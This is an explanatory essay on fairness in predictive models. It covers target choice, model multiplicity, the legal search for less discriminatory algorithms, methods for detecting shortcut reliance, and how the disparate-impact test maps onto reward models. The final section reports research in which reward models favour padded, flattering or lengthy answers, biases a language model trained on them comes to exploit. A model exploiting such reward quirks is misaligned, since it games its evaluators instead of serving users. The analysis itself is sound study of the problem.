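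In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test for cases where the construct cannot be observed. The developer names something the model should not be predicting, such as race, and checks whether the model predicts every acceptable target better than this unwanted one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but failed for race, although failing is inconclusive. A model can also pass and still be faulty. The health-cost model would probably have passed for race, because it was built to predict costs and did so well. Its fault was that it also captured access to care, which nobody had recorded as a separate variable.

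Developers can also ask experts to relabel a sample of cases. The repair company could ask experienced technicians to inspect finished repairs without telling them who did the work. But experts can share a prejudice, and averaging their opinions removes only the errors they don't share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every human label, including those that developers use to reward language models, as a mixture of the quality being judged and the social and cognitive influences on the person judging it.

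Using later outcomes as the target avoids some of these problems, but the decision itself can change those outcomes. In the pneumonia study that linked asthma to a lower risk of death, patients with asthma had survived thanks to faster treatment. Even perfectly accurate death records would have been the wrong target for deciding who needed hospital care, because doctors wanted to know what would have happened without that treatment. Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that mismatches of this kind are common in medicine and persist however good the data are.

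### When there is no better measure

Some constructs are hard to measure only because of the cost. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts detailed assessments of health needs, which a hospital could carry out, with true criminal behaviour, which nobody can fully observe. Courts and police forces use arrests instead, but arrests also depend on where the police look.

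The paper recommends checking whether a conclusion holds under different plausible assumptions about the gap between the target and the construct. Suppose police arrest 30 of every 100 people in one neighbourhood and 20 of every 100 in another. If offenders in the first are 1.5 times as likely to be arrested, the two neighbourhoods have the same rate of offending. If the ratio is higher, the second has the higher rate.

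Arrest records can't supply the ratio, because they leave out offences that police missed. Anyone who wants to treat the first neighbourhood as riskier has to show from other evidence, such as surveys of victims, that the ratio is below 1.5. Without that evidence, choosing better features will not help, because the model would only become better at predicting arrests.

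## Whether a feature is justified when another model could do without it

A feature may help predict a well-chosen target even if the company could do without it. In American employment law, this can matter at the third step of a disparate-impact case, where the claimant proposes a less harmful alternative to the challenged practice. When that practice is a trained model, the alternative is often another model.

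The other views don't include a check for whether another model could do without the feature. On the predictive view, a feature stays if it improves accuracy at all, and there is no reason to prefer either of two equally accurate models. A feature with a stable link to the outcome passes the causal test even if a model without it would do just as well. A list of permitted paths shows which differences are acceptable, but not which are avoidable. A company can also have a good reason for using a feature it doesn't need.

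### Many models with the same accuracy

Researchers call it *model multiplicity* when many models perform a task about equally well but differ in other ways, such as the features they rely on. A model that is right about eight of ten applicants could be wrong about any of 45 pairs. If it wrongly rejects two good technicians from the same ethnic group, that group loses two jobs. An equally accurate model could wrongly reject one person from each of two groups, so that each group loses one job. With 2,000 applicants and 360 errors, the number of possible sets of misjudged applicants has more than 400 digits.

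The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) recounts that D'Amour and colleagues connected it in 2022 with *underspecification*. A task is underspecified when the data and the training procedure do not determine a single model. Sorting the stars and moons, which a network could do by shape, size or location, was a small example. In larger models, even the random seed used to start training can change which model results.

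*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. A model drawn at random from this set is much less fair than the fairest model in it, so a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest one by luck. The set grows very quickly as the tolerance increases. But in a large dataset, the average model in the set is less accurate than the best possible by about the full tolerance, so a company willing to lose one point of accuracy should expect to lose about one point.

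Their result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They counted every possible way of answering yes or no for N people, which gives 2^N models before the accuracy requirement is applied. No ordinary training procedure would produce most of these models.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much models produced by ordinary training vary. They trained about four million small models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. For most combinations of dataset and method, accuracy varied by less than 5 percent between the best and worst models, while the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percent. Part of that variation came from using 45 different samples of 3,000 people. A company with one large dataset would probably see less variation,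 as the researchers expect.

### How far an alternative can go

An employer might argue that some disparity is unavoidable because the groups differ in how many of their members would do the job well. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is true. They measure a model's utility U as the share of good candidates it accepts minus λ times the share of poor candidates it accepts, where λ is the relative cost of accepting poor candidates. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of good and poor candidates, and b₁ and b₂ the share of good candidates in each group, with b₁ the larger. An alternative with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists whenever U is no higher than

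U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the repair company, 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would make good technicians, and λ is 1. Then U* is 0.8. The difference between the groups would force a disparity only if a model did better than accepting 90 percent of the good applicants and 10 percent of the poor ones. Hiring tests do much worse than that. A test with a validity coefficient of 0.3, used to accept the top half of scorers, has a utility of about 0.2.

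The formula shows that an alternative could exist, but it doesn't provide one an employer could use. The proof builds the alternative by looking up who turned out to be good, which no employer can do when hiring.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is *NP-complete*, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. An employer could cite this to excuse a failed search, but they also found an efficient method that gets as close as desired to the least discriminatory model, at least for someone who knows the whole population. If the law requires an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, and an employer's model is within that amount of the best, a claimant can't find an alternative that qualifies.

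Their simple search had modest results. They trained 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On a standard income dataset, this reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, compared with the average version. For random forests, which combine many trees, resampling the training data reduced the gap by 1 point and slightly raised utility. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points, but utility fell too. On a smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not reduce it significantly. It is therefore safer to expect retraining alone to reduce the gap by a few points than to expect the 20 percent spread that Hays and colleagues saw between extremes.

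### Alternatives that look better on old data

A claimant who already has the data can nearly always find a model that looks better than the employer's. In an extreme example from Laufer and colleagues, a rule accepts exactly the people in the employer's old records who turned out well, plus everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity among the new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, but it would be useless for the next applicant. No court would accept such a rule, but a very flexible model can memorise data in much the same way, and there is no clear line between such a model and the rule.

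Developers usually guard against this by testing a model on data they kept out of training, but in court the claimant may already have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its *projected* performance. It must be reasonable to expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original on future cases and to have a significantly smaller disparity. A simple model usually deserves more trust here than a complex one with slightly better past results.

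The choice of data also affects whether the employer was at fault. Suppose two models looked identical before the employer hired anyone, and it picked one arbitrarily. A year later, the other turns out to have had a smaller disparity among the people who applied. That is a good reason to switch models now, but not to blame the employer for its original choice. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging past conduct by the data available before deployment, and note that the best forecast for the future would use all the data.

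### Whether 81.5 percent is as good as 82

Suppose the repair company tests two models on 2,000 people whose later performance it knows, 1,000 from each of two groups.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| Accepted from the first group | 400 | 400 |
| Accepted from the second group | 240 | 340 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Model B passes the four-fifths rule and model A does not, but B makes ten more errors. The standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.9 points, larger than the 0.5-point difference between the models. If the company had tested the models on separate samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for A's advantage would run from −1.9 to 2.9 points. The data would be consistent both with B being more accurate and with B being less accurate by an amount that matters.

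A paired comparison is more precise because both models judged the same people, and only the cases on which they disagree help determine which is better. Suppose they disagree only about 100 people from the second group, whom B accepts and A rejects, and that 45 of them would make good technicians and 55 would not. The standard error of the difference is then 0.5 points, and the interval for A's advantage runs from −0.5 to 1.5 points.

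Whether B is "equally effective" depends on how large a loss must be before the company can reasonably object. If losing up to 2 points would make no practical difference, the paired test shows that B is good enough. But if the limit is 1 point, the test is inconclusive, and the company would need about 7,700 cases to settle the matter if the true difference is 0.5 points. Until it is settled, the party with the burden of proof loses. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading requires an equally effective alternative and places that burden on the claimant.

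The lender Upstart and an independent monitor disagreed over this question after Upstart agreed to let the monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) describes how the monitor treated an alternative model as equivalent if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's. By that standard, the monitor found several alternatives with less disparity. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and the two sides never agreed on a method.

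The monitor's standard is reasonable with plenty of data but too lenient with little. If the repair company had tested model A on only 200 people, the uncertainty would be about 5 points either way, and a model with 77 percent accuracy would count as its equal. With millions of cases, the standard becomes too strict because even a trivial difference lies outside the range. It is better to decide first how much loss is acceptable and then check whether the data rule out a larger loss. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) offers a related test in which the analyst specifies how large the gains in accuracy and fairness must be.

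Whether the feature is justified can also depend on how accuracy is defined. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate as the original model for each group separately. Model B would fail this requirement because all ten of its extra errors concern the second group, even though 45 more good technicians from that group would get jobs.

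The choice of model determines the outcome for the 100 people on whom the models disagree. Ganesh and colleagues object that such choices are often arbitrary. An applicant whom A rejects and B would accept can fairly ask why the company uses A, and a half-point advantage in accuracy is a weak reason when that advantage may not be real.

### Removing a feature and retraining

The third step suggests a test for shortcuts in general. The developer removes the suspect feature, retrains the model, and compares the two versions on the cases that matter. If the new version does as well, the task doesn't need the feature. Changing the feature in a finished model measures only how much that model relies on it, and a model can rely heavily on a feature that it could have learned to do without.

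The result of the test depends on which cases are chosen. In the earlier example of cows and camels, a model that didn't use the background would lose 5 points of accuracy on images like the training data and gain 40 on images like those in actual use. A developer who ran the test only on the first set would conclude that the model needed the background.

Retraining once is also not enough, because two models trained in the same way can differ. If the repair company removes the postcode and the selection ratio improves, the cause may be the new random seed. The company should train perhaps 50 models with the postcode and 50 without it, and compare the averages as well as the best of each set. The Upstart monitor went further and tried every subset of the original model's features, which for 20 features would mean more than a million subsets.

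A feature can be legitimate even if another model could do without it, because another feature may contain the same information. Suppose the company gives two bench tests that measure the same skill with independent errors. Together they correlate with job performance at 0.47, and either one alone correlates at 0.45. Dropping one test makes little difference, so each seems dispensable, but dropping both would leave the company with no measure of skill.

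The legal step handles this case sensibly, because an employer has to give up a practice only for an alternative that does less harm. The company has a reason to drop one of the bench tests if the second group does worse on it than on the other, but it can keep both if they have the same effect. A shortcut in an image model may not disadvantage any group, so the developer needs another reason to prefer a version without the feature, such as fewer failures in new places. Redundancy alone is not a reason to remove a feature, because a second measurement can be useful if the first one fails.

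A model can also pass the test without really changing, because the new version may rebuild the missing feature from others. Suppose five details on an application form, such as the applicant's school and previous employer, each correlate with a postcode index at 0.7 and are otherwise unrelated. Their average correlates with the index at 0.91. A model without the postcode could then use these details to predict almost as well as before. The company would conclude that it didn't need the postcode, even though the model still used nearly the same information.

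*Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related effect in models trained with a penalty for unequal selection. These models don't receive an applicant's race as an input, but inferring it from other details helps them reduce the penalty. They can then give lower scores to minority applicants who resemble the majority on paper, some of whom may be highly qualified.

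To check whether the new model has rebuilt the postcode, the repair company can compare the two models' selection ratios and lists of accepted applicants as well as their accuracy. If all three are nearly the same, the new model has probably rebuilt the postcode, or the old one hardly used it. Changing the postcode in the old model's inputs would show which. If accuracy holds while the selection ratio improves markedly across many retrainings, the company has a real alternative. It could then remove the five details as well, but each removal risks losing information about skill, which is why the test works better on groups of related features than on one at a time.

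### Who has to search

Black and colleagues argue that the employer should have to search for alternatives before it uses a model. Developers already train and compare many versions to find the most accurate one, so recording each version's selection rates as well adds little work. Claimants usually have neither the data nor the model. The Upstart monitor had the company's cooperation and still needed most of two years, and by then Upstart had changed its model.

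This argument has some legal support. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer must show that no acceptable alternative would serve it as well with less racial impact. The separate third step began as a remark by the Supreme Court in *Albemarle*. Black and colleagues contend that alternatives can still matter at the second step, since it is odd to call a model necessary when an equally good one is available. Under the Uniform Guidelines, while they remain in force, employers should also make a reasonable search for alternatives. But the statute expressly requires the claimant to demonstrate an alternative, so a general duty to search would probably require new legislation or a change in case law.

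The main practical objection is that a search might never end, because one more model could always be better. Hays and colleagues offer a stopping rule in which the developer decides how much one more model costs and how much a smaller disparity is worth, then stops when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. The expected gain is at most the smallest disparity found so far multiplied by the chance that the next model beats it. By their formula, this chance is, with 95 percent confidence, at most 11 percent after 60 models and 1 percent after 1,000. If the smallest disparity so far is 10 percentage points, the expected gain from model 1,001 is therefore at most 0.1 points. In their experiments, the actual gains had fallen to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models.

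Those models cost about $0.00004 each to train. Ganesh and colleagues point out that training many versions would be impractical for a company like HireVue, whose models assess written answers and video interviews, and that retraining on the same data doesn't fix any faults in the data. The stopping rule can still show that further retraining isn't worth the money, but not that the company should have stopped searching. The company might have found further improvements by collecting different features or changing the target. Black and colleagues mention tax-audit models whose disparate impact fell when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud.

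Regulators have not settled how much extra cost a firm must accept to use an alternative. Hays and colleagues note that in 2020 the US housing department said firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and that in 2023 it said some extra cost would not rule out an alternative. Black and colleagues would expect firms to make any change that pays for itself, to follow practices that research has shown to work, and to spend more when the disparity is larger.

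Zhang and colleagues prove that when a company forces a model to select groups more equally than the best predictions would, the same score will almost always mean different expected performance in different groups. This objection about accuracy assumes an ideal model with unlimited data, whose accuracy cannot be improved. Real models fall short of that ideal, so a company may find a fairer one among those it could have chosen anyway. The objection becomes stronger as the company seeks larger reductions in the gap between groups' selection rates than ordinary variation between models allows.

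If the burden of proof stays with claimants, they need cheaper ways to meet it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them to estimate the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that a model as large as the employer's could reach. A claimant could show that a better model is possible without building it. The method has passed tests only on synthetic data, and the employer would still have to hand over a sample of its training data and reveal the approximate size of its model and dataset. A court that accepted such an estimate would also be departing from the usual requirement that claimants identify a specific alternative the employer could adopt.

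## Whether reliance can be detected and judged

All the views except the predictive one require finding out what a model relies on and then judging whether that reliance belongs to the task. Researchers can now test fairly well for reliance on a feature they can name, but they are much further from listing every feature a large model relies on. Some of their tests also already contain a judgement about the task.

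### Edits, conflicting cases and internal features

The most direct test of reliance is to change one feature of an input and see whether the output changes. This is easy when the input is a table, because a developer can change the postcode and leave every other column alone. Edits to text and images usually change other things too. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence also changes its meaning.

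A developer can avoid editing by collecting real cases in which the suspected cue and the correct label disagree, such as photographs of cows on beaches. If the model makes many more mistakes on these than on other cases, it probably relies on the cue. But these cases may also differ in other ways (cows on beaches may stand farther from the camera), and they are rarer when the cue and label are more strongly correlated.

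Both methods work only for cues that researchers already suspect. Inspecting a model's internal features can reveal other cues, but researchers then have to work out what each feature represents and whether the model uses it.

### An automated search for shortcuts in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combined edits with conflicting cases in a procedure that needs no human labelling beyond the original training data. They tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, which they had trained to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has five steps:

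1. A larger language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. A program merges near-duplicates and keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. The program takes examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier gives that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
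4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The line of code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the rewriting reliably lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label.

The search kept ten of the 625 initial proposals. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The table shows four. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

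| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in probability after rewriting | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| The sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 points | BERT only |
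| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The row is weak evidence for this, because the drop of 7.4 points is nearly as large as the drop for negation. The pattern also occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, or roughly 17 in the sample of 5,000 examples, so the test may have had too few cases. The RoBERTa results are better evidence, because that model's probabilities moved by less than 3 points for three patterns that BERT relied on.

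Knowing the shortcuts helped reduce the model's reliance on them. On HANS, a test set in which shared words often point to the wrong answer, BERT scored about 52 percent, close to chance. Retraining it with a method that discounted whatever the known shortcuts could predict on their own raised its score to 65 percent.

The procedure found no shortcuts in BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. It tested lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and removing them changed the probability by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the models are supposed to detect. But the result doesn't show that the models ignore these words, because a rewrite that has to keep a review negative must replace "terrible" with something equally negative. A model that relied entirely on sentiment words would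 then give the same answer. The researchers required rewrites to keep the meaning, so they had already decided that reliance on meaning is legitimate.

That decision is harder to defend for a collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Most of the ten patterns concerned religion, race or sexual orientation, and few people would say that mentioning a group is toxic in itself. But the largest effect, about 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". By the same reasoning as for film reviews, insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing them may also make the comment less toxic, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer. The insults were listed as shortcuts because a language model proposed them in step 1 and the later steps test only whether a classifier uses a pattern, even if that pattern is a legitimate part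 of the task.

The search also misses any shortcut that does not fit into a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style. The rewriting seems fairly reliable. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

### Auditing one hiring decision

Fairness measures such as the four-fifths rule describe a whole group of applicants, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, offers a test that needs no causal diagram, unlike *PopResume*, and no access to the inside of the model. The auditor divides the features by hand into merit features and protected ones, which include close proxies. The auditor then sets the protected features to the values of the advantaged group and scores the applicant again. In symbols, the shift is

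Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

where s is the model's score, x the application and x′ the same application with the protected features changed. The auditor flags the decision if x and x′ fall on different sides of the cutoff.

Suppose the repair company's cutoff is 60 and an applicant scores 58. With a postcode typical of the advantaged group, the same applicant would score 63, so Δ is −5 and the auditor flags the rejection. If another applicant's score went from 30 to 35, Δ would be the same, but the auditor wouldn't flag the rejection because both scores are below the cutoff. An earlier version of the method scored each decision by the share of the model's reasoning that came from protected features. Barach found that it did worse than chance at finding decisions that those features had changed, because it ignored the distance to the cutoff.

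Barach tested the method on census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for advancing to the next round. The simple model used sex, race and being over 40 as inputs. Changing these protected features reversed 8.0 percent of its decisions, and 0.9 percent were rejections that became acceptances. An auditor who reviewed the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55 percent of these wrongly rejected people, compared with 6 percent for an auditor who picked cases by group membership.

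The main accuracy figure, an AUC of 0.963 for finding reversed decisions, is less impressive than it looks because the shift and the reversal come from the same two scores. An auditor who has those scores already knows which decisions changed.

If 8.0 percent of decisions changed and 0.9 percent were rejections that would have become acceptances, the other 7.1 percent were acceptances that would have become rejections. That is more than half of everyone the model accepted, which is puzzling because treating people as members of the advantaged group should hardly ever lower their scores. Age may be one cause, because the study counts people over 40 as disadvantaged although they tend to earn more than younger people.

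The test's result depends on which features the auditor counts as merit features. If the repair company listed postcode as one, the test would hold it fixed and show no bias. In the census data, reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features on the merit list that are correlated with sex, such as education and weekly hours. Whether that gap is legitimate is the question of job relatedness in employment law, and the auditor assumes an answer to it by putting those features on the list.

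### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Age is a hard case in medicine because it affects the risk of many diseases, so a model may have good reason to use it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, looked for a way to tell good uses from bad ones. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and gave it a second output that predicted the patient's age. They varied how strongly the network encoded age by strengthening or reversing the training signal from the second output. They trained 125 versions and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly were also less fair, meaning that their error rates varied more with age.

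In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. The rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was weak, at 0.22, but statistically significant. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers dropped some patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, and disappeared when they balanced the ages.

Brown and colleagues found that the amount of age information in a network was a poor guide to its fairness. They compared networks from which a probe could estimate age to within about nine years. Performance changed by 1.6 percent per decade of age on average in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47 percent in those trained on the data with the wide age gap. These results, from medical models that researchers had deliberately varied, support the distinction between encoding a feature and relying on it.

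The test can also give evidence against a shortcut. A model that diagnosed skin conditions encoded age strongly and was much worse at spotting acne in older patients, but weakening the encoding did not reliably make it fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or poor labels. The acne and X-ray results may not really differ, however. The correlations were similar, at 0.18 for acne (p = 0.07) and 0.22 for X-rays (p = 0.02), though only the second was statistically significant.

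Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of age that makes a model less fair without "considerably" improving its performance, with the user deciding what counts as considerable. The user also has to choose the measure of fairness. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) repeats this caution and adds that practitioners must check that the training signal changes the encoding. Even a clear result applies to a way of training, not to one finished model, and it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

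Shan and Mueller (2025) later made a similar separation inside an already trained language model. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, they switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. This reduced the model's stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making it worse at recognising the demographic associations of names. Switching off the features that contributed most to the model's output worked best for stereotypes about professions, while switching off features that merely correlated with the attribute worked better for stereotypes about education.

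### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

Training data often cannot show which of two rules a model is meant to learn, as in the stars and moons example. In 2024, Marks and colleagues tested whether human judgement could supply the missing information. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession predicted the label equally well, so no analysis of the labels could reveal which one the researchers wanted the classifier to use.

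The classifier used the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. To make these readable, the researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a representation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a method they called SHIFT, they identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers and looked at the texts that activated each one. They then switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that respond to female pronouns.

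They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, repeated the experiment and also tried a much simpler remedy, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training. The table shows both sets of results. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier classified least accurately.

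| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After switching off the 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After switching them off and retraining on the same biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Trained on biased data without gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Switching off the features selected by human judgement closed almost the whole gap between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. With a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose from 67.7 to 76.0 percent, and to 95.0 percent after retraining.

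The last row of the table shows that the task was too easy to prove much about SHIFT. Deleting a few kinds of word worked about as well, although the critique's classifier read an earlier layer of the model than the original did. When it read the same layer, its accuracy was 86.5 percent. The critique also found that most of SHIFT's benefit comes from ten features that respond to individual words. Switching off only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 percent. The critique says SHIFT may still work on harder problems and cites promising follow-up studies, but it calls their settings fairly artificial too.

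Judging the reliance was as easy as detecting it. Nearly everyone agrees that gender is not part of being a professor, so it hardly mattered that the researchers themselves marked the features. But if the repair company tried this and found an internal feature that responds to electronics hobbies, two recruiters might well disagree about whether to switch it off. The experiment shows that once people have made a judgement, they can build it into a model.

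### What people count as relevant

To study how people make such judgements, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about ten kinds of information that COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, draws from its questionnaire. Participants rated each kind on eight properties and on how fair it would be to use in deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The table shows how much each additional point on a property's seven-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant would call that kind of information fair to use.

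| Property of the information | Effect on the odds of "fair" |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| It can cause the person to break bail | × 1.29 |
| Someone can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |
| It is private | × 0.95 |
| Using it can harm protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
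| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

Relevance had by far the largest effect. If a participant was equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, rating it two points higher for relevance would raise the chance of calling it fair to about 86 percent, compared with about 62 percent for rating it two points higher for causing the outcome.

Participants agreed about some features but not others. In the smaller of the two samples, 95 percent thought it fair to use the current charges and 94 percent the defendant's own criminal record, but only 21 percent thought it fair to use education and behaviour at school. They split almost evenly on personality, which 46 percent called fair and 44 percent unfair. A majority called five of the ten features unfair, although none of the five was a person's race or sex.

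A single formula based on the eight ratings correctly predicted about 88 percent of participants' judgments about whether a feature was fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people weigh the properties similarly and disagree mainly about which features have them. Participants disagreed most about causes. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), consensus on every causal property was below 0.5 for every feature, and below 0.2 for the two properties related to discrimination.

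This is encouraging if disputes about fairness are disputes about facts, since better data could settle them. But relevance, the most important property, may not be a matter of fact. A person who thinks school grades should play no part in a bail decision may express that by calling them irrelevant. If so, the formula is partly predicting a fairness judgement from the same judgement in other words. The survey also gave participants no evidence about what predicts whether someone will break bail, so it can't show whether evidence would have brought their views closer together.

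The disagreement about causes is a serious problem for methods that start from an agreed causal diagram. Nastl and Hardt found that programs that infer the diagram from data have not been reliable either, so an auditor often has neither consensus nor proof about the causes.

### Which views present tools can support

Enforcing a rule against using certain named features requires testing only for those features, but requiring a justification for every feature a model relies on would take a complete list of them, which nobody can produce for a large neural network. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, leave part of each representation unexplained, and removing that part from the main stream of information between layers severely disrupted the models that Marks and colleagues studied. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his interpretability team's turn to safety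 work that it can test on concrete tasks with today's models.

The predictive view avoids the problem because it needs only new cases and their outcomes. Employers can also apply most of the legal test now, because neither validation nor job analysis requires looking inside the model. Validation examines a selection procedure as a whole, and job analysis depends on observing people at work. An employer that wants to defend or drop a particular feature can change its value and rescore the applicants, at least when applications are forms with separate fields.

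Developers can partly apply the causal view. They can rewrite inputs to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue, and compare data from several places to check whether the cue's link with the label is stable. Neither method shows which changes leave the task the same, and the survey suggests that people would disagree about the causes involved.

The purpose-based view is the hardest to apply in its strict form. DeDeo's rule, which presumes that using any property is illegitimate until justified, would exclude nearly all neural networks, because their developers cannot identify the properties they would have to justify. A weaker version is workable. A company can write down its purpose, test whether its model relies on the features that applicants or auditors suspect, and give reasons for any reliance it finds.

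The repair company could do all this for the test score, the postcode and the radio hobby, because each is a separate entry on the application. If it replaced its scoring model with a language model that read whole résumés, it could still test whether the hobby affected the score by rewriting the line that mentions it. But it couldn't be sure it had thought of everything else that affected the score.

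## Whether the legal test carries over to reward models and agents

A language model that reads résumés probably learned some of its behavior from a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which they prefer, and train the reward model to score that answer higher. In the usual formula, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a one-point lead means a 73 percent chance. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Any feature that raises the score will tend to become more common in the language model's answers, whether or not it makes them better.

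A reward model does for answers roughly what a hiring test does for applicants, which suggests the following mapping.

| Part of the legal test | Counterpart for a trained model |
|---|---|
| The job | The intended task |
| A hiring criterion | A learned feature that the model relies on |
| A disparity between groups | Whatever gives someone reason to examine the feature |
| Validation | Evidence that the feature goes with success at the intended task |
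| A less discriminatory alternative | Another model that does the task as well and causes less harm |

Employment law doesn't govern a reward model's choice between two answers, so the legal test applies only by analogy. The analogy is useful if it helps with real cases, and three such cases test different parts of it.

### Answer length

Longer answers are sometimes better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as consistency and doesn't depend on length, while information mass usually grows with length. Length is then a proxy for information, much as height was a proxy for strength in *Dothard*. There is good reason for a reward model to favour information but not padding.

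In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of padding by having a language model rewrite answers in more words while trying to keep everything else the same. The models they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. The effect is modest, on 100 questions, and some of the padding may have been informative. In their example, the longer answer about exercise adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day.

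They also tested lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of three human judges in 39.4 percent of cases. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Lists were an exception. The models preferred them 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked them too, so the models disagreed with people in only about 15 percent of cases. Heavy reliance on a feature therefore does not by itself show that the reliance is wrong.

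Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can leave it preferring short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer and a right one, and lengthened the right one from about 171 words to 477. The oldest model picked the right answer far more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to discourage wordiness, picked it less often when it was long, so an irrelevant criterion still affected their choices.

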